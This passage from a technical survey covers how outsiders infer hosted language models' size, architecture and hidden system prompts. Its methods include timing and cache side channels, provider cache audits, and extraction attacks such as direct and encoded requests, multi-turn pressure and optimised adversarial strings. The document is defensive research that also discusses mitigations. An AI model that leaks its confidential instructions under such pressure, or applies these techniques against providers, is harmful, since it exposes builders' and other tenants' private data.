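Ellis and colleagues report that NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. The median was about 400 billion, and the largest runs used about 800 billion. The cost depends on the API's price:

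| Tokens used | At $1 per million tokens | At $10 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 400 billion | $400,000 | $4 million |
| 800 billion | $800,000 | $8 million |

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues paid at most $800 to find the exact width of a commercial model. Ellis and colleagues report that NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as that attack. The real gap is probably larger, because their comparison counts every token in the vocabulary toward the older attack's use, while finding the width takes only slightly more tokens than the model's width.

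Rate limits would be a bigger obstacle than price for an ordinary account. Providers cap how many requests an account can send per minute, and the caps vary with the provider, the model and the customer. Each NightVision sample uses about 40 tokens, so 200 billion tokens means about 5 billion requests. The time this takes depends on the cap:

- At 10,000 requests a minute, it would take almost a year.
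- At 1,000 a minute, it would take nine and a half years.
- At ten a minute, a plausible limit for a trial account, it would take about 950 years.

Using many accounts, or an API that returns many samples per request, would shorten this. But a provider could easily notice the same meaningless string arriving hundreds of thousands of times.

The timing stage is far cheaper. Ellis and colleagues allot 10 million tokens to it, which would cost between $10 and $100 at the prices above. If the width is unknown, however, this stage yields only the product of width and depth. A product of 131,072 could mean 32 layers of width 4,096 or 64 layers of width 2,048, and under the LLaMA layout the first model would have roughly twice as many parameters.

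Ellis and colleagues ran every model on hardware they controlled, with no other customers competing for it, and did not test any commercial service. When they calibrated on one type of Nvidia chip and tested on another, the average error stayed at about 50%. But this required timing several other models on the second chip, and a customer may not know which chips a provider uses. NightVision shows that a single log probability still leaks information about a model's width, but it has not yet shown that anyone can extract that information from a hosted model.

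### Parameter count from obscure facts

The text-only methods cost far less. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, starts from the observation that a model can't work out the year in which a minor museum opened. It must have stored the answer during training, and larger models have room to store more such facts. (This is a different paper from the system prompt study by Li, Lin and colleagues.)

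Li compiled 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels of obscurity. A question's level depended on which of six models, ordered from smallest to largest, was the first to answer it correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated most of the easy questions. Most of the harder ones came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications. One type of question asks for a researcher's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Another model graded the answers.

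Li then gave the questions to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. On average, the score rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Reading this line backwards turns a closed model's score into a size:

estimated size ratio = 10^(difference in score ÷ 15.9)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. From these scores, Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.8 has 236 billion, a difference of about 20 times. The estimates are sensitive to small changes in the score, because five more points double the estimated size.

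To check the method, Li removed each open model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the missing model's size. The predictions were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%. Li puts the 90% prediction interval at about 3.2 times in either direction, so the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. That interval may still be too narrow. Li notes that estimates above about 1 trillion rest on only two calibration models, and the larger has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the line has to extend well beyond both to reach 4.7 trillion.

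Refusals are the largest problem. Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that declines to guess looks smaller than it is. The estimates for Claude Opus without extended reasoning were 892 billion for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats the later figures as lower bounds.

Reasoning also changes the score without changing the model's size. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it could reason before answering. On Li's line, that gain corresponds to a twelvefold increase in parameters, although the model has 1.6 trillion either way. Reasoning had a much smaller effect on most of the other models, with an average gain of 2.3 points.

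The estimates also depend on how the answers are scored. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, examined Li's first version, called the results suspicious, and criticised code that an AI agent had largely written. Li credits them with finding that the code scored answers differently from the paper's description, and that the estimates for the largest models were sensitive to the penalty for wrong answers. The revised version drops the penalty and removes 89 ambiguous questions. Li reports that changing the penalty barely affects the fit on open models but changes the estimates for closed models by a factor of two to three. A good fit on open models therefore does not show which closed-model estimate is correct.

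### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well a model has memorised 37 texts that almost every developer's training data must include, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model receives between 4 and 24 words from a text and has to give the next one.

Nikolić took 100 passages at each of six lengths from every text and from four obscure works used for comparison, and phrased each request in five ways. That makes 100 × 6 × 5 × 41 = 123,000 prompts per model, or a few million tokens. At $1 to $10 per million tokens, the test costs between a few dollars and several tens of dollars.

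Principal component analysis reduces each model's results to the single number that best separates the models. Nikolić fitted a curve from this number to the parameter counts of 19 dense open models, which ranged from 8 to 405 billion. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its parameter count from a curve fitted to the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true count.

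For mixture-of-experts and closed models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on size. This bound is either half the size that the curve predicts or the size of the largest dense open model that the target beats by a statistically significant margin, whichever is larger.

Nikolić's lower bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tested, but many were loose. They ranged from 11% of the true size for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro to 86% for WizardLM-2 8x22B. WizardLM-2 has 176 billion parameters, but the curve predicted 302 billion, so the bound held only because Nikolić halved the prediction. This contradicts his argument that a mixture-of-experts model cannot look larger than its total size because it uses only some of its parameters at a time. The 16 successes are encouraging, but if one bound in ten were wrong, all 16 would still hold about one time in five.

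He then tested 21 closed models. His figures and Li's overlap for several of them:

| Model | Li's estimate (90% interval) | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (503 billion to 5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion to 2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (677 billion to 6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (334 billion to 3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |

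The two columns are consistent, since a lower bound of 111 billion is compatible with a true size of 2.2 trillion. But the methods rank the models differently by size. Before halving, Nikolić's curve put Claude Opus 4.6 at 866 billion and GPT-4.1 at 122 billion, a sevenfold difference, while Li's estimates make GPT-4.1 the larger model. Neither author could check the answer, because the companies do not publish the sizes.

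Nikolić's bound of 9 billion parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo is slightly above the 7 billion active parameters that Finlayson and colleagues inferred from the model's width, which was itself a guess. Both figures could be right if the model also has inactive parameters.

### Recognising related models by their mistakes

Li's questions can also show whether two hosted models are related. Independently trained models rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, but models that share weights often do. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got a rare fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. The median rate for models from different companies was zero.

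This partly replaces the 2024 test for silent model changes, which needed log probabilities for many tokens. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 shared eight of the nine wrong answers they could have shared, which agrees with Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made after the main training. However, the samples are small, and the test produces some odd matches. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 come from different companies but shared 38% of 21 wrong answers, more than the 30% that Li treats as a sign of shared learned values. Li suggests following up this pair but doesn't claim that the models are related.

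### Do closed models follow the same curves?

Li expects models that know more facts to have more parameters, because earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. But 1,400 facts take up little space. At about 9 bits each, Li's figure for a founding year, they come to 12,600 bits, which about 6,300 parameters could store. Any model in the calibration could hold all the answers if its developer had trained it on them. The score therefore indicates size only if the questions are a fair sample of everything the model learned in training, and if closed models learn such facts about as efficiently as open ones, which may not be true.

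Training data can distort estimates of a model's size, because a developer who trains on more text, or on better-chosen text, can produce a model that knows more than others of its size. Li's line put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and overestimated two of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models about fourfold. Nikolić tried to avoid this problem by using texts that every developer has. He found that models largely agree on which of the 37 texts are easier to complete, and took this as evidence that they had been trained on the texts about equally often. But he compared only the order of the texts, and a model trained on twice as many copies of every text would produce the same order and a higher score.

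**Distillation.** A model trained on another model's answers learns the facts those answers contain. If they are mostly worked solutions to maths problems, the model may know little for its size. Li found that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared between 36% and 50% of its wrong answers with each of several rival companies' models, which suggests that Baidu used their outputs in training. Nikolić's curve put two versions of ERNIE 4.5 at about a third of their real size. But it did no better for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so the mixture-of-experts design the models share could be the cause.

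**Mixture-of-experts design.** Li found that total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do, probably because the model stores facts across all its experts. Size explained only 67% of the variation in scores among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, compared with 91% among all 93 models. The higher figure is partly due to the wide range of sizes, since a model with 135 million parameters is easy to tell from one with a trillion. But estimating the size of a leading closed model usually requires telling apart models that differ by a factor of two or three.

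**Quantisation.** Providers often store each parameter with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. The parameter count stays the same, but the model may lose some rare facts and so look smaller. It may also run faster, which would make NightVision underestimate its depth. Ellis and colleagues collected all their log probabilities at a single 16-bit precision, and neither text-only study calibrates for heavier compression.

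### Safeguards against these methods

Withholding log probabilities would stop NightVision's width stage in its published form. A customer could still estimate each token's probability from how often it appeared, but rare tokens would need far more samples. Rate limits also work well because the method depends on billions of requests. Random delays would make the timing stage less accurate, but they would slow the service for everyone.

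These restrictions do little against the text-only methods. Li's test takes 1,400 short questions, which a customer could fit within a trial account by spreading them over a few days. Nikolić's 123,000 prompts would strain some accounts, and he left out one Alibaba model because of its rate limits and other models because of their cost. He also had to leave out Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series because customers cannot turn off their reasoning. Li could still test models like these because the grader reads only the final answer.

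Providers could lower the size estimates by training a model to refuse obscure questions or to forget famous books, and Nikolić says his method does not withstand a provider who does this deliberately. But it would also make the product worse, because customers pay for a model that knows things. Li warns that connecting a model to a search engine or training it on the test questions would inflate the score, so a provider could also make its model look larger.

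## Audits of live services by response time

Ellis and colleagues timed replies to estimate how many layers a model has. Response times can also show whether a service has already cached the beginning of a prompt from an earlier prompt that began the same way.

A fast reply can mean that the service reused its work on an earlier prompt with the same opening. If the customer also sent the earlier prompt, the speed-up is a clue to the model's design, since only some designs allow this reuse. If another tenant sent it, the customer learns that somebody else recently used the same opening, which may be another company's system prompt.

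### Why a cached opening returns faster

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value, and uses them to relate the token to the rest of the text. In a chat model, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. The keys and values for the first 2,000 tokens of a prompt are therefore the same whatever the user types afterwards, and the service can load a stored copy instead of computing them again.

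Cached keys and values can be reused only for text that matches from the first token, because an extra word at the start of a prompt changes the keys and values of every token after it.

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single Nvidia A100 chip, using prompts with the same 2,119-token opening. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds without caching and 32.8 milliseconds with it. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* says caching cuts this delay by up to 80% for prompts longer than 10,000 tokens. OpenAI also discounts reused tokens by up to 95%.

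### Who shares the stored work

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, distinguish three scopes of sharing:

- With per-user caching, a person's requests can reuse only work from that person's own earlier requests.
- With per-organisation caching, everyone in a company's account shares one cache. An employee might then learn something about a colleague's prompts, but the company controls who belongs to the account.
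- With global caching, all of the provider's customers share one cache, and any of them can test whether a stranger recently sent a given opening.

If the model provider behind Clerkwell, the imagined contract assistant, used a global cache, an unrelated developer could send a copy of Clerkwell's system prompt and learn from the reply time that somebody was using it. Per-organisation caching would prevent this, but Clerkwell's customers would still share a cache, because the shipping company and the dental clinics both reach the model through the builder's account.

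### The 2024 audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues ran their audit in September and early October 2024. They made each prompt from 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenisers read as 5,000 tokens. The chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is less than 1 in 10^25, so a fresh random prompt almost always misses the cache. To try to produce a cache hit, one account sent a random prompt up to 25 times. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens (95%) and a different ending. The researchers limited every answer to one token, so the total response time equalled the time to first token.

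The auditors collected 250 response times for prompts with repeated openings and 250 for other prompts, in random order, and compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the time at which the share of replies already received differs most between the two sets. If 60% of the replies to repeated openings arrived within 300 milliseconds and only 20% of the others did, the gap at 300 milliseconds is 40 percentage points. The test was one-sided, so it counted only gaps where repeated openings got faster replies.

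The researchers set the significance level at 10^-8, so a service with no cache would produce a false alarm about once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times in each set, a result needs a gap of about 27 percentage points to be significant, or slightly more where the researchers tightened the level because they ran several tests.

The audits began with a single account repeating its own prompt exactly. If that showed caching, the next tests changed the prompt's ending, then used two users in one organisation, and finally two separate organisations. The most expensive tests used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each, so an ordinary customer could afford to repeat them.

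| Widest sharing detected | Services and models |
|---|---|
| Global | OpenAI and Microsoft Azure (text-embedding-3-small); Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton and Perplexity (Llama 3.1 8B); Replicate (Llama 3 8B) |
| Organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku); OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |
| No caching detected | Amazon Bedrock, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI and Together AI; Azure (GPT-4o mini) |

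Gu and colleagues found caching at eight of the 17 providers and global cache sharing at seven. The results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, which is good evidence that the audit is valid.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek had announced a cache, and the token counts in its replies showed that the researchers' prompts were hitting it, yet the response times showed no significant difference. The other eight providers with negative results may also have had caches that the test missed.

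Even where the audit detected caching, the timing of a single reply could mislead. Gu and colleagues scored how well response time separated the two sets, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score was around 0.8 for most services, but fell towards 0.5 as prompts shrank below about 1,000 tokens. On the OpenAI and Azure embedding services, the test reached significance only after the first account had sent its prompt 25 times. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services spread requests over several servers with separate caches. A prompt that a tenant sent only once would have been harder to detect there.

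Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five responded, for example by ending sharing between organisations or by correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the global sharing in its embedding service before the paper appeared.

### What a customer's own cache reveals

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that software can use to search for similar texts. OpenAI had not published its architecture, but the audit showed which of the two main embedding model designs it uses.

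In an encoder, the computation for each token depends on the whole text, including the words after it. In "the bank by the river", changing "river" changes the computation for "bank" and every other earlier word, so stored results for the opening can't be reused. In a decoder-only model, each token depends only on itself and the tokens before it, so those results stay valid. Gu and colleagues found that text-embedding-3-small replied faster to prompts that combined an opening that had been sent before with a new ending, a reuse of stored results that would not be possible in an encoder.

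The service might instead have stored the finished embedding of the old prompt and returned it for the similar new one. The researchers ruled this out by checking that the embedding changed when the prompt's ending did. The remaining assumption is that the model is a Transformer, which is very likely. The conclusion that it is decoder-only is therefore well supported, though it gives no information about the model's width or parameter count.

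Embeddings from fast replies also differed from the usual ones by 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each number. The paper's hypothesis is that OpenAI stored the keys and values at a lower numerical precision than it used to compute them.

A customer can also use their own cache to estimate the length of the provider's hidden text, because OpenAI reports how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI places cache boundaries every 2,048 tokens, starting from the beginning of its hidden system message. It then subtracts the hidden tokens and rounds the result down to a multiple of 128. If the hidden message were 200 tokens long, a match at the first boundary would give 2,048 − 200 = 1,848, which OpenAI would report as 1,792. A customer who saw 1,792 could infer that the hidden message had between 129 and 256 tokens, or that many plus a multiple of 2,048. This follows from OpenAI's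 description and has not been measured. From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI by default places the boundary at the end of a message in the customer's own prompt, so the reported count no longer reveals the hidden message's length.

### Confirming a text and reconstructing one

Checking whether the cache holds a candidate text is much easier for a customer than working out an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to recover other users' prompts one token at a time and failed, because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. One wrong token also invalidates every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own guess enters the cache and makes the next attempt look like a hit. Gu and colleagues did not rule out a better method, particularly for prompts that follow a known template.

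Addagada calculates how much knowing a prompt's template helps an attacker. The open-source serving program vLLM caches work in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker who knows nothing about a block must choose among roughly 10^83 possibilities. If only an eight-digit account number is unknown, there are 10^8. Checking whether one account number is in the cache takes, in principle, a single request.

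A shared cache is more useful for checking a suspected system prompt than for extracting an unknown one. On a service with a global cache, a fast reply to a prompt extracted from a commercial product would show that another customer had recently sent a prompt with the same opening. A slow reply would prove little, since the prompt might have expired from the cache or be cached on a different server.

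Laboratory attacks have gone further than audits of live services. Yan and Zhang ran three published attacks on their own servers, where all simulated users shared a cache and there was no defence. One attack identifies the next token of another user's prompt from 467 candidates. Another recovers a patient's name and medical condition, each from a list of 500. The third uses the order in which the server answers a group of requests.

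| Model on the researchers' servers | Next token recovered | Name and condition recovered | Token recovered from reply order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The server handled one request at a time, so no other traffic blurred the timings. Gu and colleagues raise similar objections to an earlier simulated attack, which involved no network delay, relied on knowing what kind of prompts to expect, cleared the cache between measurements and needed over 200 measurements for each token. The laboratory results show that a shared cache can leak text, but not that an ordinary customer could extract it from a commercial service.

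### Gateways that pool their customers

After the 2024 disclosures, a provider's cache might be separated by organisation and still mix strangers' prompts if an intermediary sends many customers' requests through one account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this on OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to many providers' models through a single API.

Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. He reached each model directly, through OpenRouter's default service, and through OpenRouter with customers' own provider keys. For every route, he compared requests from one account with requests from two accounts. He followed the method of Gu and colleagues, using 250 pairs of requests and 4,096-token prompts that shared their first 95%. He also recorded the cached-token count that some providers return with each answer.

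All three providers kept separate accounts apart when Fahey called them directly. Through OpenRouter's default service, all three showed some sharing between accounts:

- On Fireworks, a familiar opening cut the average time from 428 to 386 milliseconds, with a p-value of about 4 × 10^-15.
- On Groq, response times were inconclusive, but every reply that included a cached-token count showed a hit.
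- On OpenAI, response times were again inconclusive, and the counts showed a hit in 4.8% of requests.

The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own keys, which points to OpenRouter's pooled account as the cause.

The evidence is strongest for Fireworks and Groq. Fahey required more than half of the requests to report hits before treating the counts as evidence of caching, and the OpenAI result falls far short of that. The result is still hard to dismiss, because two random 4,096-token prompts would never share an opening by chance. Timing alone would not have revealed the sharing on Groq and OpenAI, and it did not reveal OpenAI's cache even within one account. A provider that hides differences in response time but still returns cached-token counts therefore leaves the easier signal exposed.

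Fahey also says Gu and colleagues showed that attackers can rebuild prompts token by token, but they reported the opposite. His own tests show that an outsider can detect a known prompt opening, but not that anyone can recover an unknown one. He notified OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

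Any application that serves all its customers through one provider account has the same structure. OpenAI's developer guide now recommends giving each customer a separate cache key, a label that the application attaches to its requests, to help prevent one customer from testing what another has sent. Fahey had found an earlier form of the key inadequate because it only influenced which server handled a request. OpenAI now describes the key as separating cache reuse between groups of requests, but the application's builder has to set it.

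### When the signal is strong enough to use

A shared cache does not always produce a usable difference in response time. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) tested what the difference depends on by comparing response times for cache hits and misses on their own servers, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The gap between hits and misses grew with the length of the shared opening, because a hit then saved more work. Larger models had bigger gaps, which appeared at shorter lengths. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, computing the opening took so little time that hits and misses looked alike. Faster hardware shrank the gap, which for the same 7-billion-parameter model was smaller on Nvidia's H100 chip than on the older A100. As more requests arrived per second, time spent in the queue came to make up most of the response time, and the gap almost vanished.

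The effect of model size may not hold on commercial services. Gu and colleagues tested Llama models of different sizes on Fireworks and found no clear relationship between size and how well timing revealed the cache. A provider may run its larger models on more chips, which would offset the extra computation.

Long system prompts favour the attacker. The commercial prompts that Li and colleagues assembled were at least 4,000 tokens long, well above the 1,000 at which Gu and colleagues found that timing becomes reliable. Heavy traffic gives a provider some protection, but an attacker can wait until traffic is light.

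### Isolation and its cost

Isolation stops requests from reusing work across a chosen boundary. Gu and colleagues recommended isolating each user, which prevents anyone from detecting another person's prompts. They expected most of the speed benefit to remain, reasoning that different users seldom send prompts that share a long opening.

Later measurements suggest that the slowdown from per-user isolation depends heavily on the service. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared isolation with global sharing on their own servers. Isolation lengthened the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Yan and Zhang found that the median rose by 44% to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model.

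Per-user isolation adds work because users' prompts share openings, above all the system prompt of an application they all use. The service has to process a 4,000-token system prompt afresh for each of the application's users. Isolation by organisation avoids this by keeping all of the application builder's traffic in one cache, which is probably one reason providers prefer it.

Addagada proposes keeping the common opening in a global cache and isolating only the text after customers' prompts diverge. He estimates that this would preserve about 93% of the time saved when a 2,000-token shared opening precedes 119 private tokens. He extrapolated this figure from his timings, and he tested the security of his wider design only in simulation. The common opening would remain exposed, so an outsider could still confirm a confidential system prompt placed there.

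Customers can learn about the model through their own cache under any form of isolation. For example, one account was enough to conclude that text-embedding-3-small is decoder-only.

### What providers now document

When OpenAI launched prompt caching, it said that it does not share caches between organisations, and *Prompt Caching 101* repeats this. The audit confirmed it for GPT-4o mini in 2024 but found that OpenAI was sharing its embedding model's cache globally at about the same time, so a provider's stated policy may not hold for every model it sells.

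Anthropic originally isolated caches by organisation, according to its *Prompt Caching (beta)*. Pennas and colleagues report that it now isolates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account. This lets a company keep its legal department's prompts out of reach of other teams, for example, but it does not separate people within a workspace. Anthropic puts every member of an organisation who signs in to its coding tool, Claude Code, with a Claude Console account into a single workspace.

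The boundary can also depend on where a customer buys access. Google Cloud limits cached Claude prompts to the customer's own project. According to Pennas and colleagues, Azure isolates caches by subscription and Amazon Bedrock by account. People who run models with vLLM have to arrange isolation themselves. After a public security notice in 2025, vLLM's developers added a setting that separates caches, but it is off by default.

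A tenant's prompt stays detectable within these boundaries for as long as the provider keeps the stored work. Anthropic's default has been five minutes, renewed at each use, with an option of one hour. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on GPT-5.6 and later models and lets customers pay to keep them for at least 12 hours.

### Sharing selectively, delaying replies and switching caching off

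Some researchers have tried to recover the speed lost to isolation by isolating only text that seems sensitive. Chu and colleagues built SafeKV, which treats new cache entries as private until software has checked them for sensitive content. Compared with full isolation, it reduced the extra time to first token by up to 40.58% and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests.

CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses stored text, regardless of its content. When a second user reuses someone else's stored opening, the system marks where the match ended and blocks later users from reusing the original owner's text beyond that point. In the researchers' tests, it allowed up to 70% more reuse than per-user isolation and cut response times by up to 30%. Administrators can let it switch itself off when the response times of hits and misses are too similar to tell apart, but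 if it switches off too readily, some attacks get through.

In tests by Pennas and colleagues, SafeKV and CacheSolidarity each left about 3% to 4% of sensitive prompts unprotected. Most of SafeKV's failures involved personal details in unusual forms, such as an e-mail address spelled out in words. CacheSolidarity fails when the secret is in the first stored block or when the attacker's first guess is right.

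The percentages understate how much these weaknesses matter for system prompts. SafeKV looks mainly for personal data, so it would probably classify a builder's instructions as safe to share. CacheSolidarity stops attackers who need many guesses, but someone who already has a complete prompt needs only one guess to check it.

Gu and colleagues point out that a provider could also disguise response times by delaying replies that hit the cache until they look like misses. Customers would lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save the computation. Chu and colleagues argue that small random delays would not be enough, because an attacker can average over many attempts. They note that hits would have to be about as slow as the slowest misses.

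Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, adds the delay only when one user tries several different continuations of the same sensitive opening. On an 8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. Mirage reduced the success rate of all three attacks in their tests to 0.4% or less. Under heavy load, it handled about 1.6 times as many requests as isolation because it does not force the server to repeat work. By default it does not delay the first guess, so it shares CacheSolidarity's weakness against someone who already has the full text. Mirage is also not designed to protect token counts, so a service that reported cached tokens would undo much of the benefit.

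Customers can sometimes avoid the risk by not using the cache. Developers turn on Anthropic's caching by adding a field to their requests, according to its *Prompt caching* page. OpenAI caches by default, but developers using GPT-5.6 or later can avoid this by choosing a mode that stores only the sections they mark, and marking none. This raises costs considerably. By OpenAI's calculation, sending the same opening ten times costs 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once with caching, and ten times that price without caching. Willison (2026) quoted a member of the Claude Code team as saying that caching makes long-running agents feasible.

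Such choices protect the customer's text but not the provider's secrets, because anyone studying the model can leave caching on for their own requests. Gu and colleagues conclude that turning caching off for everyone is the strongest protection against leaks about architecture, but they leave the decision to providers, since per-user caching puts only the provider's own information at risk.

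## System prompt extraction in the laboratory, where the true prompt is known

A shared cache can help someone confirm a suspected system prompt, but they first need a candidate text, which they usually get from the model itself. Researchers have measured how often extraction from the model succeeds by trying to recover system prompts that they chose themselves.

### Why a model can disclose its instructions

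The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so a model that can summarise or translate a document in the message can do the same with the system prompt.

Only training keeps a model from revealing its system prompt. Developers train models to do what users ask, but also to refuse some requests, including requests for text that the system prompt marks as confidential. These aims conflict when a user asks for the prompt, and the training to refuse works only if the model recognises what the user is asking for.

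Some models, including GPT-4, receive special markers that show where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins. Despite these markers, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) recovered nearly all the wording of 86% of the prompts they tested on GPT-4 in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* examines the conflict inside three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The experiment combined 10 system prompts, 100 confidentiality instructions and 200 extraction requests, or 200,000 cases per model. Whenever a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that sets how much the earlier token influences the new one. The experiment compared the average attention on the confidentiality instruction with the average on the user's request:

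instruction's share = attention on instruction ÷ (attention on instruction + attention on request)

If the averages are 0.01 and 0.03, the instruction's share is 25%. The share tended to be lower when extraction succeeded, and the difference was already present at the first token of the answer. The paper calls this attention drift.

Its explanation starts with the scores a model gives earlier tokens, which a softmax then turns into attention weights. Tokens in the request scored slightly higher than tokens in the instruction, and the softmax magnifies small differences, since a token that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. But the link between attention and disclosure is only a correlation, and a model that is about to comply with a request would probably attend to it more anyway.

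### Getting a model to repeat its prompt

The simplest way to extract a system prompt is to ask the model for it. Zhang and colleagues wrote five such requests, had GPT-4 generate 100 paraphrases of them, and tried them all on 11 models with prompts from three public collections. Trying all 105 requests on one prompt cost less than $1 with GPT-4. They counted an approximate success when their guess at the prompt contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order, and an exact success when the guess contained every sentence of the prompt word for word. Approximate success ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for the largest Llama 2 chat model. For GPT-4, exact success was 63%.

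Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model to classify each guess as genuine or invented, based on how well it agreed with other attempts on the same prompt. The guesses it rated highly were correct more than 90% of the time for most models and about 80% for Alpaca-7B.

A good guess at the system prompt can also reveal which model a service uses. Zhang and colleagues ran their recovered prompts on six candidate models and picked the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They were right for 72% of 60 simulated services, compared with 17% for random guessing. If the model is open, its width and parameter count are public.

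In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted extraction requests into 14 categories and tested them on seven models, using the prompts of 197 custom GPTs. They counted an extraction as successful if the answer contained more than 80% of the prompt in order. The best single request succeeded between 84% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. When they added protective instructions to the system prompt, the best success rate fell from 99% to 3% for GPT-4, but only from 94% to 92% for the open model Mixtral.

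A model that refuses to reveal its instructions may still agree to convert them into another language, code or file format. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, attribute this to refusal training that teaches models to recognise explicit requests for disclosure, so a conversion request looks like harmless formatting. They wrote 80 system prompts containing planted secrets and kept the 46 that models would not disclose when asked directly.

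They then asked for the same text in a common configuration-file format. Among the four models tested on all 46 prompts, leak rates ranged from 61% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 96% (GPT-4.1 mini). When the request was for Morse code, the rates were 7% to 20%. Three other models leaked 50% to 77% of the time in the configuration format, but their percentages are consistent with samples of 29 to 34 prompts, not 46. Sahu and colleagues counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak, so these rates are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

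A user who is refused a system prompt can argue with the model or build on a partial answer, because the model reads the earlier messages along with each new one. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which several rounds of conversation raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. It links the rise to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give way to the user. The figures are second-hand, but the gap is large enough to suggest that tests limited to one message can greatly understate the risk.

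**Optimised requests.** Software can search for a request that no person would think of writing. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used an open model and 16 example system prompts to search for a string of 8 to 16 tokens that made the model as likely as possible to repeat the examples. A model that has begun to repeat a text tends to continue, so they first searched for strings that produced the opening tokens and then lengthened the target text. They sent several of the resulting strings to the system under attack and kept the longest passage that any two answers shared, since two answers seldom contain the same invented text.

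Across five collections of prompts and five open models, the method recovered the exact text, ignoring punctuation, 82% of the time on average. The lowest rate for any combination of collection and model was 33%. The open model used for the search had the same architecture as the model under attack. An attacker who doesn't know which model a service uses can't ensure this match, although Hui and colleagues report that their requests also worked well on different architectures.

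### Rebuilding a prompt from ordinary answers

All these methods need the model to repeat its instructions in some form. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) showed that an outsider can extract a prompt without this. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of the 2023 study.) An assistant's instructions shape what it writes, so its normal answers contain information about them.

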